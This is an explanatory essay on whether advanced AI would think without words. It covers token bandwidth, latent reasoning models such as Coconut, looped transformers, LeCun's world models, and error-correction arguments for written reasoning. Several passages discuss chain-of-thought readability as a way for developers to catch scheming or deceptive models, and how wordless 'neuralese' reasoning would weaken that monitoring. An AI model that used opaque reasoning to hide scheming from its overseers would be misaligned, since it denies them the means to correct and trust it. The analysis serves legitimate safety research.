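# Would advanced AI think without language?

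## What it would mean for a machine to think without words

A common idea about very advanced artificial intelligence is that it would grasp the answer to a hard problem directly, without talking itself through the steps. The Pioneer's *When the smartest mind has no words*, a newspaper opinion piece, gives the broadest version of the idea, that the deepest kinds of intelligence may have nothing to do with words. The natural example is the octopus, which solves problems without a spoken language. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a blog post on current AI systems, gives a more technical version, that "language is slower and shallower than thought", so a machine that must keep turning its thoughts into words is at a disadvantage. The subject reached the general news in September 2026, after the technology site *The Information* reported on the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model.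 Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) contrasted writing ideas down in English with using a denser inner code that is faster and harder for people to follow.

For now, the strongest language models mostly work through hard questions by writing out their reasoning in something close to ordinary English, sometimes for hundreds of pages. They do this because of how they compute, contrary to the popular idea that advanced AI would think without words.

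### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that continues text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, ten tokens become ten embeddings. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer replaces the list at every position in the text with a new one that reflects a little more of the surrounding text. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state because nobody outside the model ordinarily sees it. The largest current models probably have around 100 layers, by Astral Codex Ten's estimate.

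After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). The program then picks a token, usually one of the highest-scoring. Each run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token. Between the input text and that token, the model does only arithmetic on lists of numbers. The program adds the token to the end of the text and runs another pass, repeating this until the model produces a token that means "stop".

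Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the calculation at one position draw on vectors (lists of numbers) from earlier positions. The model stores these vectors when it first computes them and reuses them for every later token, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains in an article on Astra. When the model produces its five-hundredth token, it can therefore use much of what it computed at its fortieth, which holds much more information than the fortieth token alone.

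Attention moves information forward along the text and upward through the layers, never back down, and most of the debate about wordless reasoning depends on this limit. AI 2027, a 2025 forecast written as a story, notes in a technical aside that only tokens therefore carry information from later layers back to earlier ones. Suppose a model with 100 layers reaches an intermediate result at layer 90, and the problem needs another 50 layers of work, but only 10 remain. At later positions, layers 91 and up can still read the stored result, but the 90 layers below them cannot. To start again from the bottom with the result, the model has to put it into a token.

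The resource that runs out here is called serial depth, the number of operations that must run in sequence because each needs the result of the one before. In an ordinary model, the number of layers fixes the serial depth of a single pass. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, find this strange in a general reasoning system. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most of today's language models, puts "what's 2+2" and a 30-by-30 maze through the same number of layers.

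### Four terms

A **chain of thought** is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before it answers. Each new token is fed back into the first layer, so each one adds another full pass through the layers. In Raschka's example, the model must find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, then tries 3 and 7 and checks both conditions again.

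A model's written reasoning is usually compared to scratch paper. A person who has written a number down can stop holding it in memory and move on to the next step, and *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes a model's own output as doing the same job. The essay credits Nye and colleagues with the name "scratchpad" in 2021, and Wei and colleagues with "chain of thought" in 2022. At first, people got the effect by asking a model to think out loud. Developers then began to train for it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that in mid-2023 his team saw the first results that gave it confidence in such training.

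**Latent reasoning** is intermediate reasoning that stays in a model's hidden states and never becomes tokens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes it as multi-step inference entirely in the model's "continuous" hidden state. The state is continuous because its numbers can vary smoothly, whereas a vocabulary is a fixed list of choices. Commentators often call latent reasoning "neuralese".

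A **continuous thought** is a hidden state that a model uses as its next input in place of a token. The model still works through a chain of steps, but without putting them into words. The best-known example is Coconut, an experimental model from 2024. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes it as replacing the written tokens of a chain of thought with hidden states.

A **looped transformer** runs some of its layers several times in one forward pass, a design also called "recurrent depth". Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model from July 2026 that Raschka describes, passes its hidden states through the same 22 layers twice, so it does 44 layers' worth of computation with the parameters of 22. The forward pass still produces a token, so a looped model can write a chain of thought like any other model.

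Continuous thought and looping both feed hidden states back through the model, but at different points. In continuous thought, a vector replaces a written step, so the written record shrinks by design. A looped transformer does more computation before each token, and whether it then writes fewer tokens has to be measured. Nanbeige's two rounds give it about the depth of a conventional 44-layer model, which is not unusual. A model that looped thousands of times, however, could complete a long piece of reasoning and write only a single word at the end.

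This makes "neuralese" hard to define. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, a forum post from the argument over Astra, notes that every transformer already passes wordless information from layer to layer within a pass. It proposes reserving the term for models that loop such information back for further work without going through language. Under a rival definition in the same post, a model is neuralese if its total serial computation crosses some threshold. A lightly looped transformer is neuralese on the first definition but may well not be on the second. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* avoids the label and proposes a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting any of it into words.

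### Medium, process and readability

Someone who pictures a superintelligence seeing the answer at a glance is usually assuming answers to three separate questions: whether the intermediate results are in words (medium), whether the thinker goes through steps in order or arrives in one pass (process), and whether an outsider can follow what happened (readability). Existing systems combine the answers in different ways.

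| Case | In words? | In steps? | Can an outsider follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written chain of thought | Yes | Yes | Usually, though the text can leave things out |
| A game program's search through possible moves | No | Yes | Yes, with some knowledge of the game |
| A game program's snap evaluation of one position | No | No | Only the verdict |
| A language model's immediate one-word reply | Yes | None in writing | Only the answer |
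| Continuous thought | No | Yes | Not without special tools |

Game programs are the oldest of these cases. A chess engine cannot calculate every line of play to any useful depth, so, as kripken (2026) describes, it uses some rules to pick promising lines (checking all captures, for instance) and others to estimate their outcomes. The search is step-by-step reasoning by any ordinary standard (if this move, then that reply, then this position), but none of it is in words. The estimate at the end of a line is a quick calculation that returns a number, and it is the nearest thing in the program to a player's feel for a position.

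Even a one-word reply can follow something like an intermediate step that never appears on the screen. The Free Press' *AI Isn’t Human. Stop Talking About It Like It Is* reports on Anthropic's research with its model Claude. Asked for the color of the fourth planet from the sun, Claude might answer "red" without ever naming Mars, yet a group of numbers inside the model corresponds to Mars.

Even one forward pass involves steps. It consists of a hundred or so operations in a fixed order, and a model can fit a short inference into them. People's flashes of insight presumably also take some sequence of events in the brain. Intuition here means a judgment reached in one quick pass, without intermediate steps that the thinker works through in order. The difference between intuition and reasoning is therefore a matter of degree, and the reply about Mars is somewhere near the border. For machines,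 at least, serial depth provides a numerical measure of that degree.

A machine that thinks without words may still have to work through a problem in steps. Popular accounts tend to overlook this and assume that a machine that did not talk to itself would "just know" the answer. Ge and Liao describe networks that work in steps without words. One of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model of Wang and colleagues (2025), takes in a puzzle and repeatedly runs the same small set of layers over its hidden state, improving its answer as it goes. It has 27 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), against 124 million for the small version of GPT-2 behind Coconut, and it learned from roughly 1,000 examples. It succeeded on very hard Sudoku puzzles where models that wrote chains of thought failed completely. Ge and Liao caution that Sudoku, mazes and grid puzzles all have one clean form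 of answer for the network to converge on, and that it is much less obvious how the method would cope with open-ended language.

People can also watch this machine's progress. If they print its provisional answer after each round, they see the broken Sudoku rules disappear a few at a time. Wordless reasoning can therefore be partly readable, and this is easy with a board game or a puzzle because people can recognize the intermediate states. They can't recognize the hidden states of a language model, but researchers have begun to train interpreter models that translate those states into plain English. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* places this technique close to the state of the art but warns that the interpreters tend to make up an answer when they cannot decode a state.

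A chain of thought written in words can still be hard to read. Some Chinese models write theirs in a mixture of English and Chinese, and others drift into a jargon of their own. The essay on "Thinkish" takes its name from this kind of writing. In a passage quoted in Language Hat's *On Thinkish*, the essay distinguishes Thinkish from neuralese because Thinkish is still language, though compressed and strange, and a reader could in principle work it out with enough effort. Even a perfectly clear chain of thought is not a complete record of what happens inside the model, as Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, so a reader who follows every sentence can still miss part of what produced the answer.

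Readability matters most to people who work on AI safety, because developers read chains of thought to catch models that scheme or deceive. Much of the alarm over Astra was about readability, and much less was about whether words are a good medium for thinking. People confuse the two issues because giving up words in current language models usually means giving up readability too.

### Three positions

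Most of the disagreement is about the medium of thought. On one view, language is a slow, narrow channel that more capable machines will drop once their designers find a workable alternative. On the opposite view, language or something structured like it is necessary, because some thoughts could not exist without words or symbols. A third view, between these two, is that thinking is mostly wordless but words are a useful tool for it, as notepaper is for a mathematician.

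The view that thought requires language has a long history. Scientific American's *You Don't Need Words to Think* quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who held that the purpose of language was "to make possible thoughts which could not exist without it", and then cites brain studies as evidence against him. A recent AI paper supports the in-between view. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that hidden states often carry a decisive part of the computation before the visible text fully reveals it.

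The MIT cognitive scientist Evelina Fedorenko, interviewed for Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?*, says there is now strong evidence that people do not think in language. She also says her field's best current guess is that much of human thought resembles pieces of computer code. This is a version of the language of thought, a proposed inner code with parts and a grammar that a mind uses to think whether or not it speaks. Someone who accepts this idea can agree that a machine doesn't need English and still expect to find symbols and rules for combining them somewhere inside it. The human comparison does not obviously favor either side, and *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists it on both sides of its table, saying that natural language may not play a large part in human thinking but that people still rely on it a lot.

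## The case that language limits machine thought

The best-known version of this case comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain develops "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027 and builds it into a model called Agent-3. Agent-3 sends its hidden states back to its own early layers, so it can reason for a long time without writing anything down. *AI 2027* compares an ordinary language model to a person with short-term memory loss, who must keep notes to know what is going on a few minutes later. That person could make slow and painful progress in mathematics, but would find it much easier to remember.

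Alexander returned to this point in September 2026, after the reports about OpenAI's Astra. He wrote that a model passes subtle ideas from layer to layer a hundred times in a row, but then has to spell them out in letters that Phoenician miners invented around 1800 BC and read those letters back in before it can continue.

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* argues that a model that can both write and compute at length in its hidden states must, in the limit, be at least as capable as one that can only write. It can do everything the other model can, and it has an extra method to use when that is more efficient. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show whether training would find a good use for the extra method, or what the drawbacks would be.

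The authors guessed that cost was why, to their knowledge, no leading company had yet put the idea into its best models. Training on existing text is fast because a model can practice on every word of a sentence at once. In "This is an example", the software already knows which words come before each prediction, so it can make all the predictions in parallel. If each prediction also needs a vector from the one before, they have to run one after another, and expensive chips stand idle. The authors expected this trade-off to look much better by April 2027, because techniques would improve and companies would do more of their training after this first stage, when the model learns largely from answers that it has to produce in order anyway. *13 Arguments* gives some support for the second expectation. It reports that companies until recently used about 100 times as much computing power on the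 first stage as on later training, whereas xAI's announcement of its Grok 4 model seemed to imply roughly equal amounts.

The forecast includes alternatives. Models might learn artificial languages that are efficient but hard for people to read. Or the first systems to automate AI research might still think in mostly honest English, which, according to the forecast, would make its story "importantly different and more optimistic".

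### How much a token can carry

The central argument is that tokens have low bandwidth compared with a model's hidden state. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and 17 such answers can pick out one item from 131,072 (2 to the power of 17). A token from a vocabulary of that size therefore carries at most 17 bits. If the model's hidden state is a vector of 7,168 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, it takes up 114,688 bits, about 6,700 times as many.

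*AI 2027* gives a more cautious ratio. It assumes a vocabulary of about 100,000, so a token carries 16.6 bits, roughly as much as one number in a vector of thousands. It concludes that neuralese could potentially transmit "over 1,000 times more information". Reading notes by patrick-llgc (2026) compare 10 to 20 bits per token with 65,536 bits for a vector of 4,096 numbers. The exact ratio depends on the model, but both sources put it above 1,000.

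The 17-bit figure overstates how much information a token usually carries. A token carries that much only when every item in the vocabulary is equally likely, and ordinary text is far more predictable. When a model gives the next word a 90 percent chance and that word appears, it conveys about 0.15 bits.

The problem is that the other number measures storage rather than usable information. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, but a network may behave identically across many of them, and different parts of a vector may hold the same information. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, a forum post that takes up the *AI 2027* argument, states the hidden assumption that more than about 17 of the roughly 10,000 bits computed in a pass must be useful. The post calls this plausible because further training might make more of them useful, but it offers no measurement.

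*13 Arguments* also raises the opposite possibility, that tokens sort the vectors into just the bins that matter and the model discards only what is superfluous. It responds with a remark paraphrased from the researcher Eric Drexler, that it would be strange if the best possible language for machines that can use rich vectors consisted of tokens that stand for mouth noises. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but it relies on what would be surprising and gives no estimate of the loss.

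A chess position fits into fewer than 240 bits, because each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece. That is 14 tokens if each token carries the theoretical maximum amount of information. Real notation takes more, but not thousands of times more. Many of the intermediate results that a reasoner needs are smaller still, such as a number, a name, or the fact that a case is impossible. The exact way a cloth has folded takes far more information, and a model that had to carry it from one stage of its work to the next would be badly constrained by how little each token can hold.

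In a sense, the hidden-state vector contains no information that the text lacks. An ordinary language model computes this vector from the text so far by a fixed calculation, so the same text gives the same vector again, apart from rounding. When the model reduces the vector to a token, it loses results it has already computed, though it could compute them again if it had enough layers.

### What a token cuts off

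Most of a transformer's earlier work stays available, because attention lets later positions read the vectors computed at earlier ones. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* is therefore mistaken in claiming that, from the point of view of the next forward pass, everything except the single token is "deleted", and that the model's store of earlier vectors does not change this. In a standard transformer with 100 layers, a 1,000-token chain of thought leaves about 100,000 sets of vectors for later positions to read. *AI 2027* acknowledges this in its technical passage, which makes its comparison with memory loss hard to defend. A closer comparison would be a person who remembers most of what they thought but can use each memory only at the stage of thought where it arose, or later.

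A model's top layers can pass results back to its bottom layers only through the tokens it writes, which matters when each result depends on the one before. Suppose a model reads the moves of a game and has to keep track of the position. If the position after the first move is ready at layer 10, the position after the second can be ready at layer 11 at the earliest, and so on. Unless the model finds a shortcut, a long enough game uses up all the layers. Writing the position down makes it available at layer 1 again.

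The argument therefore survives mainly as a claim about depth, and bandwidth is secondary. Having to put a result into tokens is a minor limitation if the result is short and easy to state, but a serious one if the result is large or nobody has words for it. In those cases, a model that could send a vector back to its first layer would have a real advantage. How often hard problems produce such results is an empirical question, and the figure of 6,700 is no evidence either way.

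A wider channel could still use words. The same forum post proposes that a model produce many English tokens in each pass while reasoning, then return to one at a time for its final answer. Ten tokens would carry up to 170 bits, in words that people could still read. The author concedes that this only replaces the bottleneck with another unsolved problem, producing many good tokens at once. *13 Arguments* suggests that a narrow channel may even help, because early layers can specialize in basic work, such as parsing syntax, when they do not have to deal with everything the previous pass had accumulated by its end.

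### Committing to a word, and paying for grammar

Writing a token also forces a choice. Suppose a model working on a proof rates two methods almost equally, 55 percent for one and 45 for the other. Once the program picks the first, the text doesn't show that the choice was close, and every later word has to continue from it. In *JEPA-Reasoner*, Liu, Chen and Woodruff (2025) argue that today's models tie reasoning so closely to producing tokens that errors in wording compound. Their design does all its reasoning in hidden states and puts the result into words separately.

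A vector could, at least in principle, keep both methods open. But a model that has committed to one method in writing can still switch. Attention still gives the upper layers access to the hidden state behind the near tie, and the model can always write "alternatively" and go back. Committing early then makes the text longer, which is less efficient when each token takes a full pass. Failing to detect a bad choice is a worse problem, and reasoning in vectors would not obviously fix it.

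The other complaint about written reasoning is that much of it is padding. In *The Latent Space*, a survey of work on hidden-state computation, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that most tokens in a chain of thought serve "textual coherence rather than substantive semantic contents". These tokens keep the grammar correct and the topic continuous, and they meet the requirement that each token plausibly follow the last. A chain of thought for a hard problem may run to thousands of tokens, and the model needs a full pass for each one, whether it is a key number or the word "the".

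This is probably the easiest of the arguments to accept, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the survey draws. A model uses as many layers to produce "therefore" as to produce a number, and later positions can read the resulting vectors, so the model may be doing useful computation while it outputs a filler word. Padding is also more a fault of prose than of symbols. Mathematicians removed most of it centuries ago by writing equations, and a model could likewise drop articles and connectives while still using language.

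### Knowledge that resists words

Yann LeCun, who received the Turing Award in 2018 and was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has a more basic objection to language, telling Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that "much of human knowledge and thought has nothing to do with language". He thinks people are too ready to see intelligence in anything that speaks well. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 lecture he called systems that manipulate language "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". In October he told an audience in Seoul that language "turns out to be easy" but the real world does not, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026).

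LeCun draws his evidence largely from everyday skills. In a keynote at the computer-vision conference ECCV (translated into Chinese in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*), he points to a house cat that reaches the top of a tall cupboard by springing off the wall and the furniture. A ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher with almost no instruction. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while developers with billions of hours of recorded driving have not built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

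LeCun also compares the amount of data a child sees with the amount a language model is trained on. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has roughly a million nerve fibers, each carrying about one byte per second, so the child's brain has received around 10^14 bytes through vision alone. Developers train a large language model on about the same amount of text, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

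The calculation has the same weakness as the bandwidth argument, because it counts raw data as if all of it were useful. Most of what the eye receives in one second repeats what it received the second before. People blind from birth never receive this stream, yet they reason as well as anyone else. LeCun also bases his own research program on the premise that a good learner should discard most of the detail.

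That program rests on what he calls a world model, a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. He spent about ten years, by his account mostly failing, on systems meant to predict every pixel of the next video frame. Anyone can predict that a pen balanced on end will fall when released, but not in which direction. A network that has to predict every pixel uses its capacity on such unpredictable details. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), first turns the scene into a vector that leaves out those details, then predicts the next vector. The system can plan by trying out actions in this model and comparing the results. It can break large goals into smaller ones, as a person plans a trip to Paris without thinking about each muscle movement.

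LeCun's proposed machine would think without words, but it would still work through a problem step by step rather than by intuition. It would differ from today's models in what the steps consist of. LeCun holds that reasoning is a kind of search, and his main complaint about language models is that they do not search. In the ECCV keynote he says that no reasoning goes on inside the network while it produces a single token, and he describes chain of thought to Gamble as a "very, very inefficient" way to make such a system approach reasoning. The keynote claim is too strong, since one pass can include an intermediate step, such as identifying Mars on the way to "red".

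It is less clear that LeCun's examples show a limit of language. The billions of hours of driving data are camera and sensor recordings paired with the driver's actions. They contain hardly any words, yet systems that learn by imitating them still fall short of the teenager. The difficulty seems to lie in how present methods learn, whatever the medium. The examples do make it plausible that a machine needs more than text to balance, grasp or steer. They are weaker evidence that a machine reasoning about tax law or number theory would do better without words. LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he says manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning".

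Others would not grant LeCun even that exception. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* pairs his view with a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues that AI systems should build up physical intuition in simulated environments before they derive formulas or write code. This would extend the argument from bodily skill to science. But LeCun acknowledges in the keynote that language models already win mathematics olympiads, so some abstract work evidently does not require physical intuition.

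LeCun also has a commercial stake in the question, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models. The line between language models and world models may be less sharp than he draws it. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, calls the division "unnecessarily binary" and treats language models as a degenerate special case of world models. Language models do fit LeCun's definition if the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the text with that token added is the next state. Whether such a model captures anything about cups and staircases depends on how much of the world it can recover from what people have written.

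### A narrow channel is not an empty mind

LeCun said at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). An essay in The Verge, excerpted in Briefly's *Is language the same as intelligence?*, uses neuroscience to reach a similar conclusion. The essay argues that language models are fundamentally models of language and that human thinking is largely independent of language, so there is little reason to believe that ever better language models will match or surpass human intelligence.

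The bandwidth argument does not support this one, though people often combine them because both find fault with language. The bandwidth argument holds that tokens are a bottleneck because something rich goes on inside the model and too little of it gets out. The essay in The Verge doubts that anything of the kind goes on inside. *AI 2027* accepts the bottleneck and still expects systems that grew out of language models to outdo the best human programmers, with or without neuralese.

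The essay's conclusion could also be false even if both its premises are true. The brain evidence, if it holds up, shows only that people think without language. Training on text determines what a model has to predict, but not how it computes the prediction. A model can better predict the last line of a proof or the next move in a published chess game if it can work out some of the mathematics or the position, and it does that work in vectors, which are not language either. If thought and language are separate, a system that outputs only language might be doing very little thinking or a good deal. Finding out requires examining both what the model can do and what happens in its hidden states.

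## The case that words make machine reasoning work

The engineering case for written reasoning is that writing steps down lets a model reuse methods that people have recorded, keeps small errors from building up, and leaves a record that the model can check and pass on to tools, other models and people. A machine reasoning in vectors would have to get each of these benefits some other way. This case doesn't depend on the claim, made by some philosophers, that thought is impossible without words.

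### Methods that people have already written down

Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, spoke to Quanta Magazine in April 2025 about two early models that reason in vectors. He said that a language model can learn any pattern of reasoning that exists in text, and that people use those patterns. Vectors allow many more ways to get from a question to an answer, he said, including "all kinds of possibilities that aren't actually going to be helpful".

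People have published an enormous amount of step-by-step work, from school textbooks to arguments on programming forums. A model trained to continue such text has already learned to split a problem into cases, or to check an answer by substituting it back. Later training mostly has to make it do these things more often and at the right moments. As *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out, there is no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors, which is one reason models that reason in vectors are hard to train.

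Coconut, the best-known model that reasons without words, gets around this by learning from written steps first and then replacing them with vectors a few at a time. Without that gradual schedule, its accuracy on grade-school math problems falls from 34 percent to 14, according to figures collected by Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*. That is lower than the 16.5 percent for a model that answers with no intermediate steps.

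This also suggests that a model could learn from text and then reason without writing. The argument from inheritance supports starting with words, but it doesn't show that a model must keep using them. Trial and error might also find good methods that nobody has written down.

### Rounding away errors

If each step of a calculation makes an existing error 1 percent larger, the error grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps (1.01 to the power of 1,000), so an error of 0.001 becomes 21. But if the only allowed symbols are whole numbers and the machine rounds to the nearest one after every step, the same error grows only to 0.00101 before rounding removes it. Rounding removes any error smaller than half the gap between neighboring symbols, which is 0.5 here. Without rounding at each step, the error passes 0.5 after about 625 steps, and rounding at the end can no longer recover the right value.

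*The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese*, a forum post, applies this argument to tokens by comparing a language model with a telephone network. An analog relay amplifies the signal along with any noise it has picked up. A digital relay matches what it receives to one of the permitted signals and sends a fresh copy. A model does the same when it chooses a token. Its final hidden state is never exactly right, but if it still picks the right token, the next pass starts from the same embedding as it would have after a perfect calculation. If the model passed on a vector of 4,096 numbers instead, nothing in the vector would distinguish the error from the rest. Tomar (2025) similarly argues that a listener matches each sound to a known word before moving on, so one slurred word does not blur the next.

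Attention lets later positions read earlier vectors with all their errors, so some noise bypasses the tokens. But this noise can grow through only one stack of layers, as a reply under the forum post explains, because of the same one-way flow that makes tokens a bottleneck. If an error grew by 1 percent a layer, 100 layers would multiply it by 2.7.

Zou and colleagues tested the idea on the small version of GPT-2. They added random noise to the hidden states of a Coconut model that takes six vector steps, and to the states from which an ordinary model picks its tokens. As the noise increased, the ordinary model's accuracy on math problems stayed level up to a threshold and then dropped sharply, while Coconut's began to fall immediately. The result fits the argument, but six steps are too few to show what happens over a thousand. They also added the noise to the ordinary model at the point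 most favorable to it, just before it picks a token and so rounds the noise away.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* reports almost the opposite, that disturbing Coconut's vectors has little effect. Its explanation is that the model relies on shortcuts in the test data and the vectors contain little of the reasoning, so noise in them does little harm. The two findings may be compatible, because the second study used tests of general knowledge and reading, where a shortcut can often produce the answer, whereas an arithmetic problem needs an exact number.

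Rounding can also fail. If the true value is 7 and the error has reached 0.6, rounding turns 7.6 into 8, and the fraction that hinted at an error is lost. Tokens therefore replace steady drift with occasional outright mistakes. If each step has a 1-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, a chain of 1,000 steps has only a 37 percent chance of containing no mistakes.

The reply in the forum post is that a wrong token is at least a definite event, which a model can find and reconsider. If such checks repaired nine mistakes in ten, the chance of a sound chain would rise to about 90 percent. But a model has to learn to find and repair its mistakes. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem in discrete diffusion models, which start with blanks and gradually fill in symbols. In standard training, the half-finished examples contain blanks and correct symbols but never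 wrong ones, so the model gets no practice at repairs. The paper's remedy is to train the model on the states it produces, including its mistakes.

A vector system might also learn to correct itself. In the analysis by Zou and colleagues, the outcome depends on a factor *L*, the most by which one step can stretch the difference between two states. If every step adds fresh noise of size σ to each of a vector's *d* numbers, the expected squared error after *M* steps is

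*dσ²* (1 − *L*^(2*M*)) / (1 − *L*²).

Strictly, this is an upper limit, since a step may stretch some differences by less than *L*. With *L* at 1.01, a typical error after 1,000 steps can reach about 148,000 times the noise of one step. With *L* at 0.99, it can reach only about 7 times that noise, however long the chain. The paper says that errors accumulate even in stable systems, but when *L* is below 1 they do so only up to a fixed limit.

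But a step that shrinks every difference also shrinks the ones that matter. If each step multiplies differences by 0.99, two different intermediate results would end up about 23,000 times closer together after 1,000 steps, and the machine could no longer distinguish them. It needs many separate stable states, so that a slightly displaced vector returns to the nearest one and different results stay apart. Quanta Magazine reports that Tom Goldstein's team at the University of Maryland built a looped model that stops looping when its vectors have almost stopped changing. Networks can evidently learn to settle, though not necessarily on the right answer. However, a network with many separate stable states is rounding its vectors without a vocabulary, so this defense of wordless thought makes it less continuous.

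### A record that others can use

A written step stays unchanged as the reasoning continues, so a model at line 4,000 can reread line 40, detect a conflict between the two and correct one of them. The philosopher Andy Clark describes the same benefit for people in a passage quoted in the notes *Embodiment, Action, and Cognitive Extension*. Once someone puts a thought into words, it "becomes an object for both ourselves and for others", and they can then ask whether it is true.

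Written reasoning is easier to share than reasoning stored as vectors. A program can save both, but a separately trained model encodes information differently in its vectors, and ordinary calculators and compilers don't accept hidden states as input. A written calculation can pass from one model to another, then to a calculator, then to a person who has never used either model.

Besides their value for safety, readable steps can make a model more useful. A comment under *13 Arguments* quotes a user who switched to Anthropic's 3.7 Sonnet for one task. The user didn't think it was the smarter model, but found it much easier to prompt effectively and credited its visible reasoning.

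A model could still reason in vectors and use words only when it hands work over. *13 Arguments* replies that a useful system has to produce essays, emails and code anyway. Translating its inner concepts takes extra work if they are far from human language, and keeping them wordless brings less benefit if they are close. This argument is more persuasive for an agent that runs a program and reads the result every few moments than for a system that calculates for a week and reports one number.

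### Language as a tool for a mostly wordless mind

Clark (1998) takes a middle position in *Magic Words*, treating language as a tool for thinking as well as for communicating. He compares it with a slide rule, which turns a hard multiplication into reading marks on a scale, a task that suits the brain better. The user's own ability to multiply doesn't change. Numerals show the same effect. Most adults can work out 47 × 38 on paper, but few could multiply XLVII by XXXVIII without converting them first.

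*Word, Niche and Super-Niche* (Clark, 2005) describes language as a structure that people build and then think inside, much as some animals build the places they live in. Clark (2006) adds that words don't just trigger inner thoughts but remain part of the reasoning. But in a line that Wheeler quotes, Clark says that language "complements but does not profoundly alter the brain's own basic modes" of representation and computation.

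The philosopher Daniel Dennett reaches a related view in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), which ranks creatures by how they find good actions. "Darwinian" creatures have fixed designs, and natural selection removes the bad ones. "Skinnerian" creatures try things and repeat whatever works. "Popperian" creatures test an action in an inner model before risking it in the world. "Gregorian" creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, improve that inner model with tools that others have designed, above all words.

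LeCun's proposed machine would be a Popperian creature, since it tries out actions in a world model, and such a creature needs no language. Dennett thinks words add so much because they let each brain benefit from other brains' work. In Lupyan and Bergen's example, a child needs practice before checking for traffic becomes a habit, but being told "Look both ways before crossing the street" sets the goal in seconds. Dennett goes further than Clark and thinks it very likely that none of the thoughts in his own lecture could occur to a creature without language.

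If this view carries over to machines, a more capable machine would have good reason to keep some notation. But Clark's example also supports the opposite conclusion, since people abandoned the slide rule once they had electronic calculators. Writing helps people partly by making up for a small working memory, which a machine may not have. The comparison is also imperfect because brains worked without words for millions of years, while a language model learns from text from the start.

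### Whether the symbols have to be words

Mathematical proofs help separate language from notation. To prove that the square of an even number is even, write the number as *n* = 2*k*. Then *n*² = 4*k*² = 2(2*k*²), which is twice a whole number. The equations contain nearly all of the argument, and a reader who knew no English could follow them. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, a program checks that each step follows from the rules, so an author can't cover a gap with the word "clearly", as they could in an English proof. Lean's symbols are not speech, but they provide a lasting record that others can check more strictly than prose.

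*Languages as designed latent spaces* (2026), a blog post, suggests why such languages help. In a programming language with strict rules about data types, such as Lean, almost every change the rules allow means something, so following the rules helps the user avoid nonsense. The post makes the same claim about ordinary grammar, which is less convincing. Grammar evidently does little to rule out nonsense, since, as the post also notes, an articulate person can pick up a field's jargon and produce passable nonsense in it.

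Experiments on small models also suggest that the benefit of writing out steps comes from notation rather than English. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, trained models on math problems whose written solutions were equations without English sentences. One problem asks how many of a company's 600 employees got neither a promotion nor a bonus, and its solution begins "600*30/100=180". A small Llama model averaged 52.8 percent accuracy over four tests when it wrote out the equations, and 46.7 percent with the best of four methods that used vectors instead.

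The team's own system writes only some tokens and uses vectors for the rest. In training, a separate program rated the importance of the tokens in each step. The system kept the top fifth and replaced each stretch between them with one vector. It reached 49.1 percent with reasoning about nine positions long, compared with 24 positions for the full equations. It also withstood added noise better than Coconut. When the team trained another model on solutions in prose, the tokens it wrote had a far higher share of numbers and a lower share of function words than the full text.

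The results depended on which tokens the system kept. With a Qwen model, keeping the most important ones gave 65.4 percent, a random selection 64.1, and the least important 62.1, almost the same as Coconut's 62.0. Writing just any symbols is therefore not enough, and they probably have to carry the intermediate results. The gap between the best selection and a random one is small, though, and appears to come from single runs. Full written solutions still did best, at 71.3 percent, so some of the omitted tokens were useful.

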